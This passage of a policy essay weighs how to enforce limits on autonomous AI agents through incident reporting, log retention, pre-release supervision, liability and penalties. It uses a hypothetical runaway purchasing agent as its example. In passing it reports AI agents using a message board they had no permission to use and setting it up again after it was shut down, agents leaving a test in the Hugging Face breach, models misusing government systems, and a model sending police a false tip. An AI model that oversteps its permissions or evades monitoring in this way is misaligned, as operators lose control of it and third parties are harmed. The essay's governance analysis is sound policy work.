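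The investigator reruns day 19 twenty times on the same version of the model. With the original settings, the agent orders at least thirty truckloads in eighteen of the runs. When she adds the warehouse's capacity to the instructions, it never orders more than six. When she turns the approval step back on, every large order stops in the manager's queue. She can now say that Marlow gave its agent too little information and removed the check that might have caught the order. But the reruns cannot show whether a tired manager would have approved the forty trucks. To judge that, she would have to look at how often he had rejected orders before day 1.

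### What companies must report

Most existing and proposed rules cover only the developers of the most advanced models, and most apply only to serious harm or behaviour that points to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions and deadlines in California, New York and the European Union. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Moran introduced in the House a few weeks before the Kill Switch Act, is the broadest of the federal bills.

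| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House notice, October 2026 | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | None stated |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; resisting shutdown; hiding from monitoring; loss of control | 15 days | Up to $2 million a day |
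| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that the Commerce Secretary designates | Evading oversight, theft of model weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days | Up to $2 million a day |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deceiving the developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
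| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same as in California | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Set by member states |

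CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois S.B. 315 with the California and New York measures, which rely mainly on safety frameworks that developers write and publish.

The White House notice is the broadest rule but also the weakest, because it states no penalty. The Super Intelligence Force issued it on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, and declared that reporting "is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting system, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes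 Off Script*).

State reporting thresholds are so high that they exclude obvious warnings. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. State officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI notified European authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

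Even the Kill Switch Act might not have covered that hack, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. A prosecutor could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had left it. GovAI would require developers to report incidents and near misses during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the doubt. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers near misses only if luck prevented the harm. A developer whose last safeguard held after three others had failed would not have to report it unless another part of the bill applied.

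A more basic problem for an autonomy limit is that these rules mostly cover AI systems that escape or defy their operators. The federal guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. But the operator of Marlow's agent removed the control itself, and the agent then did what its settings allowed. Marlow is also not a frontier developer, its fire caused only $3 million of damage, and a purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system under European law. None of the rules in the table seems to require Marlow to report anything.

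To enforce an autonomy limit this way, a government would have to require deployers to report incidents. The threshold for reporting could be low, such as any unapproved order above $50,000 that caused a loss or had to be reversed. Outsiders would also need a way to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and agents, and notes that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many for finance and business operations. When a firm runs an open model on its own machines, a supplier or a customer may be the only outsider able to notice a problem.

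### How much surveillance remains

Investigators depend on existing logs, so someone has to record ordinary use too, including use by firms that never break a rule. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period by default, and for longer when agents do risky work such as helping with financial decisions. They cite Anthropic's policy in 2025, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage rules.

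A 30-day retention period would have been just enough at Marlow, where the authorities ordered the firm on day 25 to preserve its records. If the price of solvent had dipped twenty days later, the order would have come on day 45, and the logs of the first two weeks of unsupervised trading would have been gone. Delays of that length are realistic, since Anthropic took about two months to notice that one of its models had sent police a false tip. The six-year retention period in the Future of Life Institute's model law would solve this problem, but at a constant rate of use, a developer that kept everything that long would hold about 73 times as much private material as one that deleted it after 30 days.

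Investigating after incidents protects privacy better than continuous surveillance does, mainly because most of these records expire unread. Until they expire, hackers could still steal them and litigants could obtain them through the courts.

In 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. Those users had nothing to do with the dispute. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection, because attackers can sometimes still identify people.

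Live monitoring probably costs more to run than keeping logs for later investigation, because classifiers must process every interaction and people must sort through the alerts. It also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Stored logs need space and security, but investigators spend time on them only when something has happened.

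However, the two approaches overlap. Under the Kill Switch Act, the 15 days start when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, so the clock never starts for a company that never checks its systems. To close that gap, the law would have to either require companies to monitor their systems or start the clock when a careful company would have noticed the incident. Either rule would have companies, rather than the state, monitor the systems continuously.

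Keeping the logs out of officials' hands reduces the risk of abuse. An official with a live feed could search it for a journalist's drafts or a competitor's prices, and nobody outside the agency might know. An investigator has to ask a company for records, and the company can object. But this protection depends on what can trigger an investigation and on how independent the investigators are. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary decide whether an incident had occurred, and its subpoena power does not require one. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, to report to it informally. Requiring a judge's approval before investigators could open users' logs would be a reasonable safeguard.

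Privacy and evidence conflict most sharply in "zero data retention" services, in which an AI company agrees not to store an approved customer's inputs and outputs. A hospital or law firm might have good reasons to want this. But if Marlow had used such a service, the developer would have had no activity log to hand over. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse.

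Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic now offers a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Software checks use as it happens and the company does not keep the conversations, which is nearly the reverse of enforcement after the fact. A customer who mainly fears leaks might reasonably find this system more private than one that relies on later investigation.

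An autonomy limit allows a partial compromise, because proving a breach takes much less evidence than explaining an accident. Marlow could keep one line for each order, recording the time, the amount, who approved it and whether the approval step was on. To make tampering detectable, each line could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous line, and Marlow could deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside body every day. If anyone later changed or removed a line, the fingerprints would no longer match. The outside body would learn nothing about Marlow's business from the fingerprints. This record would prove that nobody approved the forty truckloads, but it would not explain why the agent ordered them or expose a clerk who approved everything without looking.

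### Candour and punishment

A candid incident report might explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that the same report could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, so heavier penalties give companies more reason to stay silent. If Marlow's foreman had sent the trucks back, Marlow could have reported a useful near miss and been fined for it. It would probably have avoided the fine by saying nothing.

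Aviation separates the search for causes from the assignment of blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars plaintiffs from using its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though they can still use the facts its investigators collect. The Federal Aviation Administration handles punishment. It generally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to NASA's confidential reporting system, as long as no crime or accident was involved.

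The AI Incident Reporting Act takes a similar approach. Nobody could use a report, or material a developer created solely to prepare it, in a lawsuit, prosecution or administrative proceeding against that developer. Governments also could not use the information to bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer would remain liable for the incident if others could prove their case with information they obtained independently.

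Much would depend on what "independently" means. Suppose a company reports a strange purchase on day 19, and an investigator then demands the log for that day. The company could argue that she knew where to look only because of its report. If courts agreed, a firm could break an autonomy limit, report itself first and avoid the penalty. A law enforcing such a limit should explicitly allow the use of logs and settings histories, however the investigator learned of them.

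The Kill Switch Act, which Moran also sponsors, offers much less protection. It would shield companies' reports from public-records requests but not from use in court, and voluntary disclosure would be only one factor in setting a fine. The White House may be moving toward leniency. The software company Emergent reported in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that in November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage companies to report incidents. If so, it changed course about five weeks after warning that it would not tolerate delay. GovAI suggests piloting such safe harbours.

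Supporters of heavy penalties can reply that the law could punish concealment more severely than the incident. Suppose the fine for a breach is $1 million, and Marlow sees a 20% chance that officials will discover it without a report. If Marlow reports the breach, it pays $1 million. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of paying the fine plus a penalty for concealment, so that penalty must exceed $4 million to make reporting cheaper on average. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty must exceed $19 million. Halving the fine for firms that report themselves would lower these figures to $1.5 million and $9 million. Daily fines can reach such sums quickly. At $2 million a day, a developer under the AI Incident Reporting Act could owe $20 million after ten days of silence.

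This reply works best for a solvent company that knows about its breach and has some reason to fear discovery. It does little to improve reports, since a company can file on time and disclose as little as possible. It also works less well on individuals. Khanna's planned bill would subject employees who disable safeguards to prosecution, and in the United States a person, unlike a corporation, can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. Marlow would have to hand over the settings history, but the manager could decline to say whether his boss had told him to switch off the approval step.

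Promising not to use the manager's answers against him would do fairly little harm to the prosecutors' case, because the settings history already proves the breach. His answers might also lead them to the boss. Forgiving the breach itself would do much more harm, because a firm could then run its agent unsupervised until something nearly went wrong and escape the penalty by reporting it.

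## The case for supervision before harm, alone or combined with liability

An investigator can act only after someone notices that something went wrong. Supporters of supervision before harm want officials or independent experts to examine AI systems earlier. The Kill Switch Act would also require companies, before anything goes wrong, to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

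Supervision need not be intrusive. Suppose the law required sellers of purchasing agents to include an approval step for orders above $50,000, and customers could not switch it off. Marlow's manager could not have removed the step, and no official would have needed to read Marlow's records. This works like Shavell's fence around the reservoir, because inspectors can check a few sellers more cheaply than thousands of customers. The rule would not reach a firm that built its own agent on a freely downloadable model, and it would not help if a clerk approved every order.

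### Violations that do no visible damage

Agents can exceed their permissions for weeks before they hurt anyone, as they did before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's timeline, as reported in The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, begins on 12 May 2026 with the first entry on a message board that the agents had no permission to use. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet, but did not understand the implications. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents quickly set the board up again.

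Until the breach, no outsider had a loss to sue over or an incident to report. An independent inspector inside the company might have recognised the warning in May. She might also have misread it, as OpenAI's own staff did, but she would have had less reason to let the tests continue.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked senators in September to require such inspectors. Roll Call reports that he wants evaluators embedded in AI companies while the companies develop models and use them internally. He argues that the tools for detecting deceptive models are getting worse, and that governments should act before models learn to hide their deception (Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*).

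Developers' internal use of AI is a growing gap in after-the-fact enforcement. Hobbhahn says Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If an autonomy limit covered AI research, a developer could break it every day without giving any customer or neighbour grounds to complain.

Embedded evaluators would also inform lawmakers. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told the same hearing that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems do (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senator Hawley, who chaired the hearing, supports both liability and supervision before harm. He summed up his liability plan as "if you break it, you pay for it", and he has sponsored a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

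### The limits of lawsuits

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) make a more general critique of liability in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They accept that liability has several advantages, including that courts can judge each case on its facts and that companies find it harder to win over many courts than one agency. But they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one.

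One reason to supervise AI developers before harm occurs is that liability works slowly. A claim can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so judges get few chances to say what the law requires of AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the threat of long litigation can make companies careful. They also point out that judges sometimes cap a company's liability for enormous losses because they consider the full amount unfair, and that juries may struggle with the technical evidence. Many of the experts who could help a jury have close ties to the AI companies.

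Liability relies on each company's own estimate of the risk, which is a particular problem when several companies face the same decision. Suppose five developers are considering whether to release an agent that has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, and they estimate that chance at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer that believes 1% is the most likely to go ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. A safety rule that binds every developer does not depend on the most optimistic one's estimate.

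Ramakrishnan has since become more critical of relying on liability. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so the threat of lawsuits discourages it from investigating. The need to prove causation can also reward developers for the riskier choice of making a model downloadable. If a criminal uses such a model for a cyberattack, victims may never prove which model it was, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers has logs.

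Legislators could respond by allowing extra damages against developers that failed to look for risks or hire independent auditors, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. His objection is stronger for research into how a model might misbehave than for simple breaches of an autonomy limit. The law can specify which approval records a firm must keep, but it can't list the experiments a curious engineer would have run.

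### Racing

Companies racing one another have further reasons to ignore damages they might owe years later. Suppose a safety test would cost a developer $250 million in lost sales, and skipping it would lead to an expected $400 million in damages five years from now. If the developer discounts future money at 15% a year, those damages are worth about $199 million today, so it skips the test. If it also sees a 40% chance of going out of business before the judgment, the figure falls to about $119 million. Courts can add interest to awards, which helps offset the discounting but not the chance that the developer goes out of business. If a regulator forbids release until the developer has run the test, skipping it means losing sales immediately.

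A race to release first can keep liability from deterring harm, even when companies pay damages promptly and in full. For example, two developers might compete for a market worth $10 billion to whichever releases first. Each could release now, causing $4 billion in expected harm, or spend six months on tests that would prevent that harm. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the market.

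A developer whose rival tests expects $5 billion if it also tests and $6 billion, after damages, if it releases without testing. If the rival releases without testing, the developer expects nothing from testing and $1 billion from releasing. Each therefore releases whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both tested. Damages would have to exceed $5 billion, which is more than the harm, to change either decision. Most of what a developer gains by hurrying comes from its rival, so the company gains much more than society does. A rule that made both developers test would solve the problem, provided it covered every serious competitor.

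The leading companies appear to be racing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the September hearing that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing to reach superintelligence by automating AI research (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Financial trouble could make such a race more dangerous. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous claim might take greater risks to try to earn enough to survive.

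Even Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that liability cannot deal fully with racing. In Weil's example, a developer speeds up a race by publishing details of its model that help weaker competitors catch up. The leaders may then hurry and take less care. If one of their models causes harm, the victims cannot realistically sue the developer that published the details, because the causal chain is too long.

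### Weil's reply

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil responds directly to van der Merwe and colleagues. He thinks most of their objections apply to current tort law and could be met by changing it. Legislators could announce strict liability in advance, so companies would not have to wait for decades of judgments. Companies change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay, and a clear statute can create that expectation on the day it passes. Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, so that if they were overconfident, a more cautious insurer would also assess the risk.

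He also argues that regulators face the same technical questions as courts, but earlier and with less information. A jury hears a case after a particular system has failed in a particular way, while a regulator must decide how much testing to demand before anyone knows how the system will fail. Regulators are also best at enforcing precautions that already work, but nobody yet knows how to make AI of unlimited capability safe.

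This reply deals well with slow courts but less well with racing, because the two developers above would release their models even under perfect strict liability. It also depends on legislators passing a demanding liability statute before the first disaster, and legislators who can do that can perhaps pass a testing requirement too.

Ramakrishnan disputes part of Weil's case for strict liability. Weil says that negligence law can do little about a decision to release a dangerous model if no known precaution would have helped. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by knowingly selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. If he is right, present law covers more than Weil thinks, though it still applies only after harm occurs.

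Weil accepts that liability has other gaps besides racing. A foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country may ignore a judgment, unless governments agree to enforce one another's judgments. Public agencies are often immune from suit, and their officials respond more to political pressure than to damages, so liability would be much less effective if governments took over the leading AI companies. Developers may also be unable to protect their models from foreign intelligence services, however much they expect to pay in damages. Weil would accept security rules and direct government help for that problem.

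### Aguirre's scheme

Aguirre wants to forbid the most dangerous AI altogether, but he also gives liability a large role. He is concerned about systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls a system general if it can do many tasks its developer never specifically trained it for, and intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent, but neither is general.

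The law would treat building or running a system with all three properties as an abnormally dangerous activity. Its developers, providers and hosts would be strictly liable for any harm, jointly and severally, but end users would not. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre includes these penalties for individuals because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to these companies.

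Developers whose systems qualify for any of several safe harbours would face ordinary fault-based liability instead of strict liability. A system would qualify if it is weak, narrow or passive, if its developer used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow, or if the developer can show that it is safe and controllable. For most of these safe harbours, the developer would have to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and get an agency or an accredited auditor to approve it. For the computation safe harbour, credible estimates would be enough.

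To count as "passive", a system must be very limited in its ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. Marlow's agent would not qualify because a manager could switch off the approval step. If the agent ran on a leading general model, the developer and host could owe the neighbour $3 million without proof of fault. Marlow would probably count as an end user and face only an ordinary negligence claim.

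Aguirre would also let judges halt the training or use of AI that endangers the public. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has already asked a California court for a narrower order. It sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, seeking no damages, only an injunction against entering other people's computer systems without permission (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". An injunction can prevent future harm, but someone must first learn enough about the danger to persuade a judge.

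Licensing would come later, with requirements that depend on how many of the three properties a system has.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
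| Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

For systems strong in all three properties, this amounts to a ban until someone can provide the guarantee. Many of today's leading models would probably be in that group, because they are general, match experts at some tasks and can easily be run as agents.

Aguirre puts liability first because it can be put in place quickly. Developers are already liable for some of the harm they cause, so legislators could clarify and strengthen the rules without first writing detailed technical standards. Regulation takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and some of its main duties will take effect more than six and a half years later. Once licensing exists, complying with it would become the safe harbour. In the long run, Aguirre thinks liability is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk"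 and that AI needs a regulator, as aviation and medicines do. He adds that developing a system and only then deciding that it is unsafe is dangerous, because by then companies will want to use it and others may steal it.

### When two systems work better than one

Shavell's companion model, in which the regulator cannot tell safer firms from more dangerous ones, also shows when combining a minimum safety standard with liability works better than using either alone.

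Three firms use purchasing agents. Without human checks, each agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss each year. Basic checks cost $10,000 and reduce the chance to 4%, while full checks cost $30,000 and reduce it to 1%. The table shows the cost of the checks plus the remaining expected loss.

| Firm and possible loss | No checks | Basic checks | Full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationery buyer, $100,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | $31,000 |
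| Tool buyer, $300,000 | $30,000 | $22,000 | $33,000 |
| Solvent buyer, $2 million | $200,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |

Ideally, the stationery buyer would have no checks, the tool buyer basic ones and the solvent buyer full ones, for a total of $82,000. A regulator with one rule for everyone would require full checks, at $114,000, because basic checks would leave the solvent buyer too dangerous.

Now suppose there is no regulation and firms are strictly liable, but they escape half of all claims. The solvent buyer still chooses full checks. The tool buyer expects to pay only half of any loss, so it chooses none, and the total is $90,000. If the law also requires basic checks, the tool buyer must adopt them, while liability still leads the solvent buyer to choose full checks. The total falls to $86,000, lower than under either system alone. The best minimum requirement is lower than it would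 be without liability, because it no longer has to restrain the most dangerous firm. Shavell gets the same result in the general case.

The gain over liability alone is only $4,000, so inspections that cost more than that would cancel the gain. If every victim sued and every firm could pay, liability alone would produce the ideal result, and the minimum would force the stationery buyer to waste $4,000. If victims sued successfully only one time in twenty, even the solvent buyer would do no more than the law required. Liability would then add legal costs and little else, so the regulator should return to requiring full checks.

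Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find another reason to combine supervision with liability: firms often cannot predict what a court will consider reasonable care. Suppose the solvent buyer faces a negligence rule and thinks a court is 80% likely to accept basic checks. Basic checks then cost it $26,000, including $16,000 in expected damages, while full checks cost $30,000 and protect it from liability. It chooses basic checks, and society bears $90,000 in costs instead of $50,000. A minimum standard can correct this underspending on care, but uncertainty also makes some firms overspend, which a minimum cannot correct.

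Safety standards also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, and a statutory autonomy limit would do the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in this way. Complying with a standard does not normally protect a firm from all liability. An autonomy limit could therefore work like the basic checks in the example, and liability could cover the dangers it missed.

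Legislators could weaken this combination by giving compliant firms too much protection. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes proposals that would make AI companies immune from liability in exchange for audits and disclosure. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such immunity would remove the incentive to do more than the rules require, and so stop safety practices from improving while the field is young. Aguirre's safe harbours are less generous, because a firm that qualifies can still be sued for negligence.

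### What supervision costs

Supervisors have to look often to catch a violation that lasts only a few weeks. An inspector who checked Marlow's settings on one random day a year would have about a 6% chance of arriving during the 22 days between the manager's switch and the fire. Gardhouse and colleagues find that intermittent oversight under the EU's AI Act does not equip regulators to supervise agents effectively or intervene in what they do. More frequent checks would catch more violations but would also bring supervision closer to continuous surveillance of firms that have done nothing wrong.

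Aguirre tries to limit the intrusion by monitoring hardware, which would give officials no direct access to data or models. He admits that people would still object on privacy grounds and that government control over computing would look "a lot like a nationalization of computation". The intrusion could also grow. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed the same trend, a cap on computation would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years to block the same abilities, and officials would have to supervise many more machines.

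Supervisors also make mistakes. Suppose a licensing agency reviews 1,000 planned deployments, of which ten are dangerous. If it correctly refuses 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the others, it stops nine dangerous deployments and about fifty harmless ones. That trade-off might be very good if each dangerous deployment could kill thousands of people, but poor if the worst outcome is a large delivery of unwanted solvent. Weil says regulation almost entirely stopped the development of nuclear power in the United States, even though nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas. A court that wrongly finds a firm liable also does damage, but the firm can usually keep selling its product.

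The power to refuse permission is open to abuse. Officials could favour a friendly company or delay a critic's licence, and the delay might ruin a small firm before a court could review it. Large developers can also influence the rules. Under the AI Act, companies help write the standards they must meet, and Gardhouse and colleagues think this could weaken the constraints on agents. Governments struggle to afford the experts they need, and national authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, which can slow both down. So a fair comparison would set imperfect courts against an understaffed agency under constant lobbying.

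Aguirre and Weil both favour strict liability for dangerous frontier systems, and both think nobody can yet guarantee that very capable AI is safe. They disagree about whether to address the remaining danger by requiring a regulator's permission beforehand or by imposing larger damages afterwards. For an autonomy limit, the answer depends on whether heavier penalties can make up for violations that go unpunished, how many violations anyone would notice and trace, and whether the violators could pay. It also depends on whether some violations could do so much harm the first time that no later penalty would matter.

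## Whether heavier penalties can replace likelier detection

The idea that heavy penalties can make up for weak detection goes back to the economist Gary Becker. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money.

Suppose a firm would be worth *W* if it obeyed an autonomy limit, and would gain *g* by breaking it. The authorities catch and punish a violator with probability *p*, and the penalty is *f*. A firm that breaks the limit ends up with *W* + *g* if it isn't caught and *W* + *g* − *f* if it is, for an average of *W* + *g* − *pf*. A firm that cares only about its average result will obey if the expected sanction, *pf*, exceeds the gain, *g*, because breaking the limit would then leave it with less than *W* on average.

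The penalty therefore has to exceed *g*/*p*. If running an agent unsupervised would earn the firm $20 million, and the authorities catch 5% of violations (an assumed figure), the penalty must be more than $400 million. If they caught half of all violations, a penalty above $40 million would be enough.

Both policies deter this firm equally well, but the rare penalty is cheaper to run. Catching more violators takes inspectors, software and court time, while a larger fine only moves more money from the firm to the treasury. If it costs the state $60 million a year to catch half of violators and $5 million to catch one in twenty, the rare penalty saves $55 million a year. Far fewer law-abiding firms also have to show officials their records. Becker argues that if offenders respond only to the expected sanction, the cheapest policy is to let the detection probability fall almost to zero and raise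 the fine to match.

### Why rare penalties may deter less than the formula implies

Becker gives several reasons for not going that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh. Society may also dislike a system that ruins one offender and leaves nineteen others alone. In his model, the best response to more damaging offences is usually both a heavier punishment and a higher chance of conviction. He found the same pattern in American figures for serious crimes in 1960. If breaking an autonomy limit is very dangerous, Becker's analysis is a reason to spend more on detection too.

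How well a penalty deters also depends on attitudes to risk. A 5% chance of losing $400 million and a 50% chance of losing $40 million have the same average loss, but someone who dislikes risk will fear the first more, and someone who enjoys risk will fear the second more. Becker thought most criminals probably enjoyed risk, because studies of crime rates usually found that a higher chance of conviction deterred more than a proportionally heavier punishment.

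Firms must also know roughly what *p* is, and rare penalties give them little evidence. If twenty firms break the limit in a year and each has a 5% chance of being caught, there is a 36% chance that the authorities catch none of them. An executive who sees her competitors go unpunished might conclude that the true probability is about 1%. A $400 million penalty then seems to cost her firm only $4 million on average, so she decides to break the limit too.

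Large penalties make investigators' mistakes more expensive as well. If a law-abiding firm has a 0.1% chance each year of being wrongly found in breach, a $400 million penalty costs it an average of $400,000 a year, against $40,000 for a $40 million penalty. Some firms would respond by not using agents, even for tasks that the law allows. Heavier penalties also give firms more reason to hide breaches. If managers respond to a tenfold increase in the penalty by deleting more logs, and the chance of detection halves as a result, the expected penalty rises only fivefold.

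Good records can greatly reduce the penalty that the formula requires. Suppose Marlow's agent places twenty unapproved orders, each of which earns $10,000 and has a 5% chance of starting an investigation. If investigators could prove only the order that caught their attention, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 per order. But with Marlow's settings history, they could prove all twenty. The chance that at least one order starts an investigation is 64%, so a total penalty of about $312,000, or $15,600 per order, would cancel the $200,000 gain. This assumes that Marlow keeps the records long enough and can't alter them. Under those conditions, a record-keeping law may deter violations more than a tenfold increase in the fine.

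### Multiplying damages

The same reasoning applies to damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily calls for punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. An injurer who does $3 million of harm and has a 25% chance of being held liable should owe $12 million, of which $9 million is punitive. On average it pays $3 million, the same as if victims always sued and won.

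This rule would add little or nothing to Marlow's bill for the fire, which the neighbour could hardly overlook. If the drums had instead leaked slowly into the groundwater, the multiplier might be large. Because the multiplier depends only on how likely the injurer was to escape liability, the rule can require large punitive damages for an honest mistake and none for an outrageous act in public.

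| Chance that the injurer has to pay | Total damages for $1 million of harm | Punitive damages compared with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 million | 1 to 1 |
| 20% | $5 million | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | $10 million | 9 to 1 |
| 5% | $20 million | 19 to 1 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $50 billion | 49,999 to 1 |

American courts can rarely apply the lower rows. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver for $50,000 and assured him that he wasn't liable. A jury then awarded $185,849, and the insurer initially declined to cover the amount above $50,000. The driver and his wife sued the insurer, and Utah's highest court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It did so partly because of testimony that the insurer's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000, although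 at those odds the matching rule would require far more than $145 million.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution, and that the limit may be as low as one to one where compensation is already substantial. The matching rule can therefore work only if injurers pay at least 10% of the time under a nine-to-one limit, or at least 50% of the time under a one-to-one limit.

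In the decision, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier suggestion that a higher ratio might be necessary where "the injury is hard to detect". But it also found that the insurer's small chance of being punished had little to do with the harm to this couple, and it barred courts from using one lawsuit to settle other people's hypothetical claims. Both points are hard to reconcile with the matching rule, which makes the injurer who gets caught pay for all the cases in which injurers escape.

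Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses may fare slightly better, because courts can compare the award with the harm the plaintiff might have suffered as well as the harm that occurred. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg cited a 1993 case in which the Court upheld an award that was 526 times the actual damages but ten times the plaintiff's potential loss. However, this comparison covers only potential harm to the person suing. If Marlow's drums had nearly set fire to a whole town, one neighbour could not easily recover on behalf of everyone else.

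These ratios apply to punitive damages. Fines paid to the state are subject to a separate constitutional ban on excessive fines, and legislators setting a specific penalty by statute probably have more room than a jury. A large statutory fine would also help plaintiffs, because courts compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. In the insurer's case, the most relevant civil penalty was only $10,000.

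### Prices and sanctions

Even damages multiplied to fully offset the chance of escaping payment might not stop a firm from breaking an autonomy limit. For example, an unsupervised agent might earn a firm $20 million and do $8 million of harm. If the firm has a 5% chance of having to pay, the matching rule sets damages at $160 million, so the firm expects to pay $8 million and keep $12 million. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter it.

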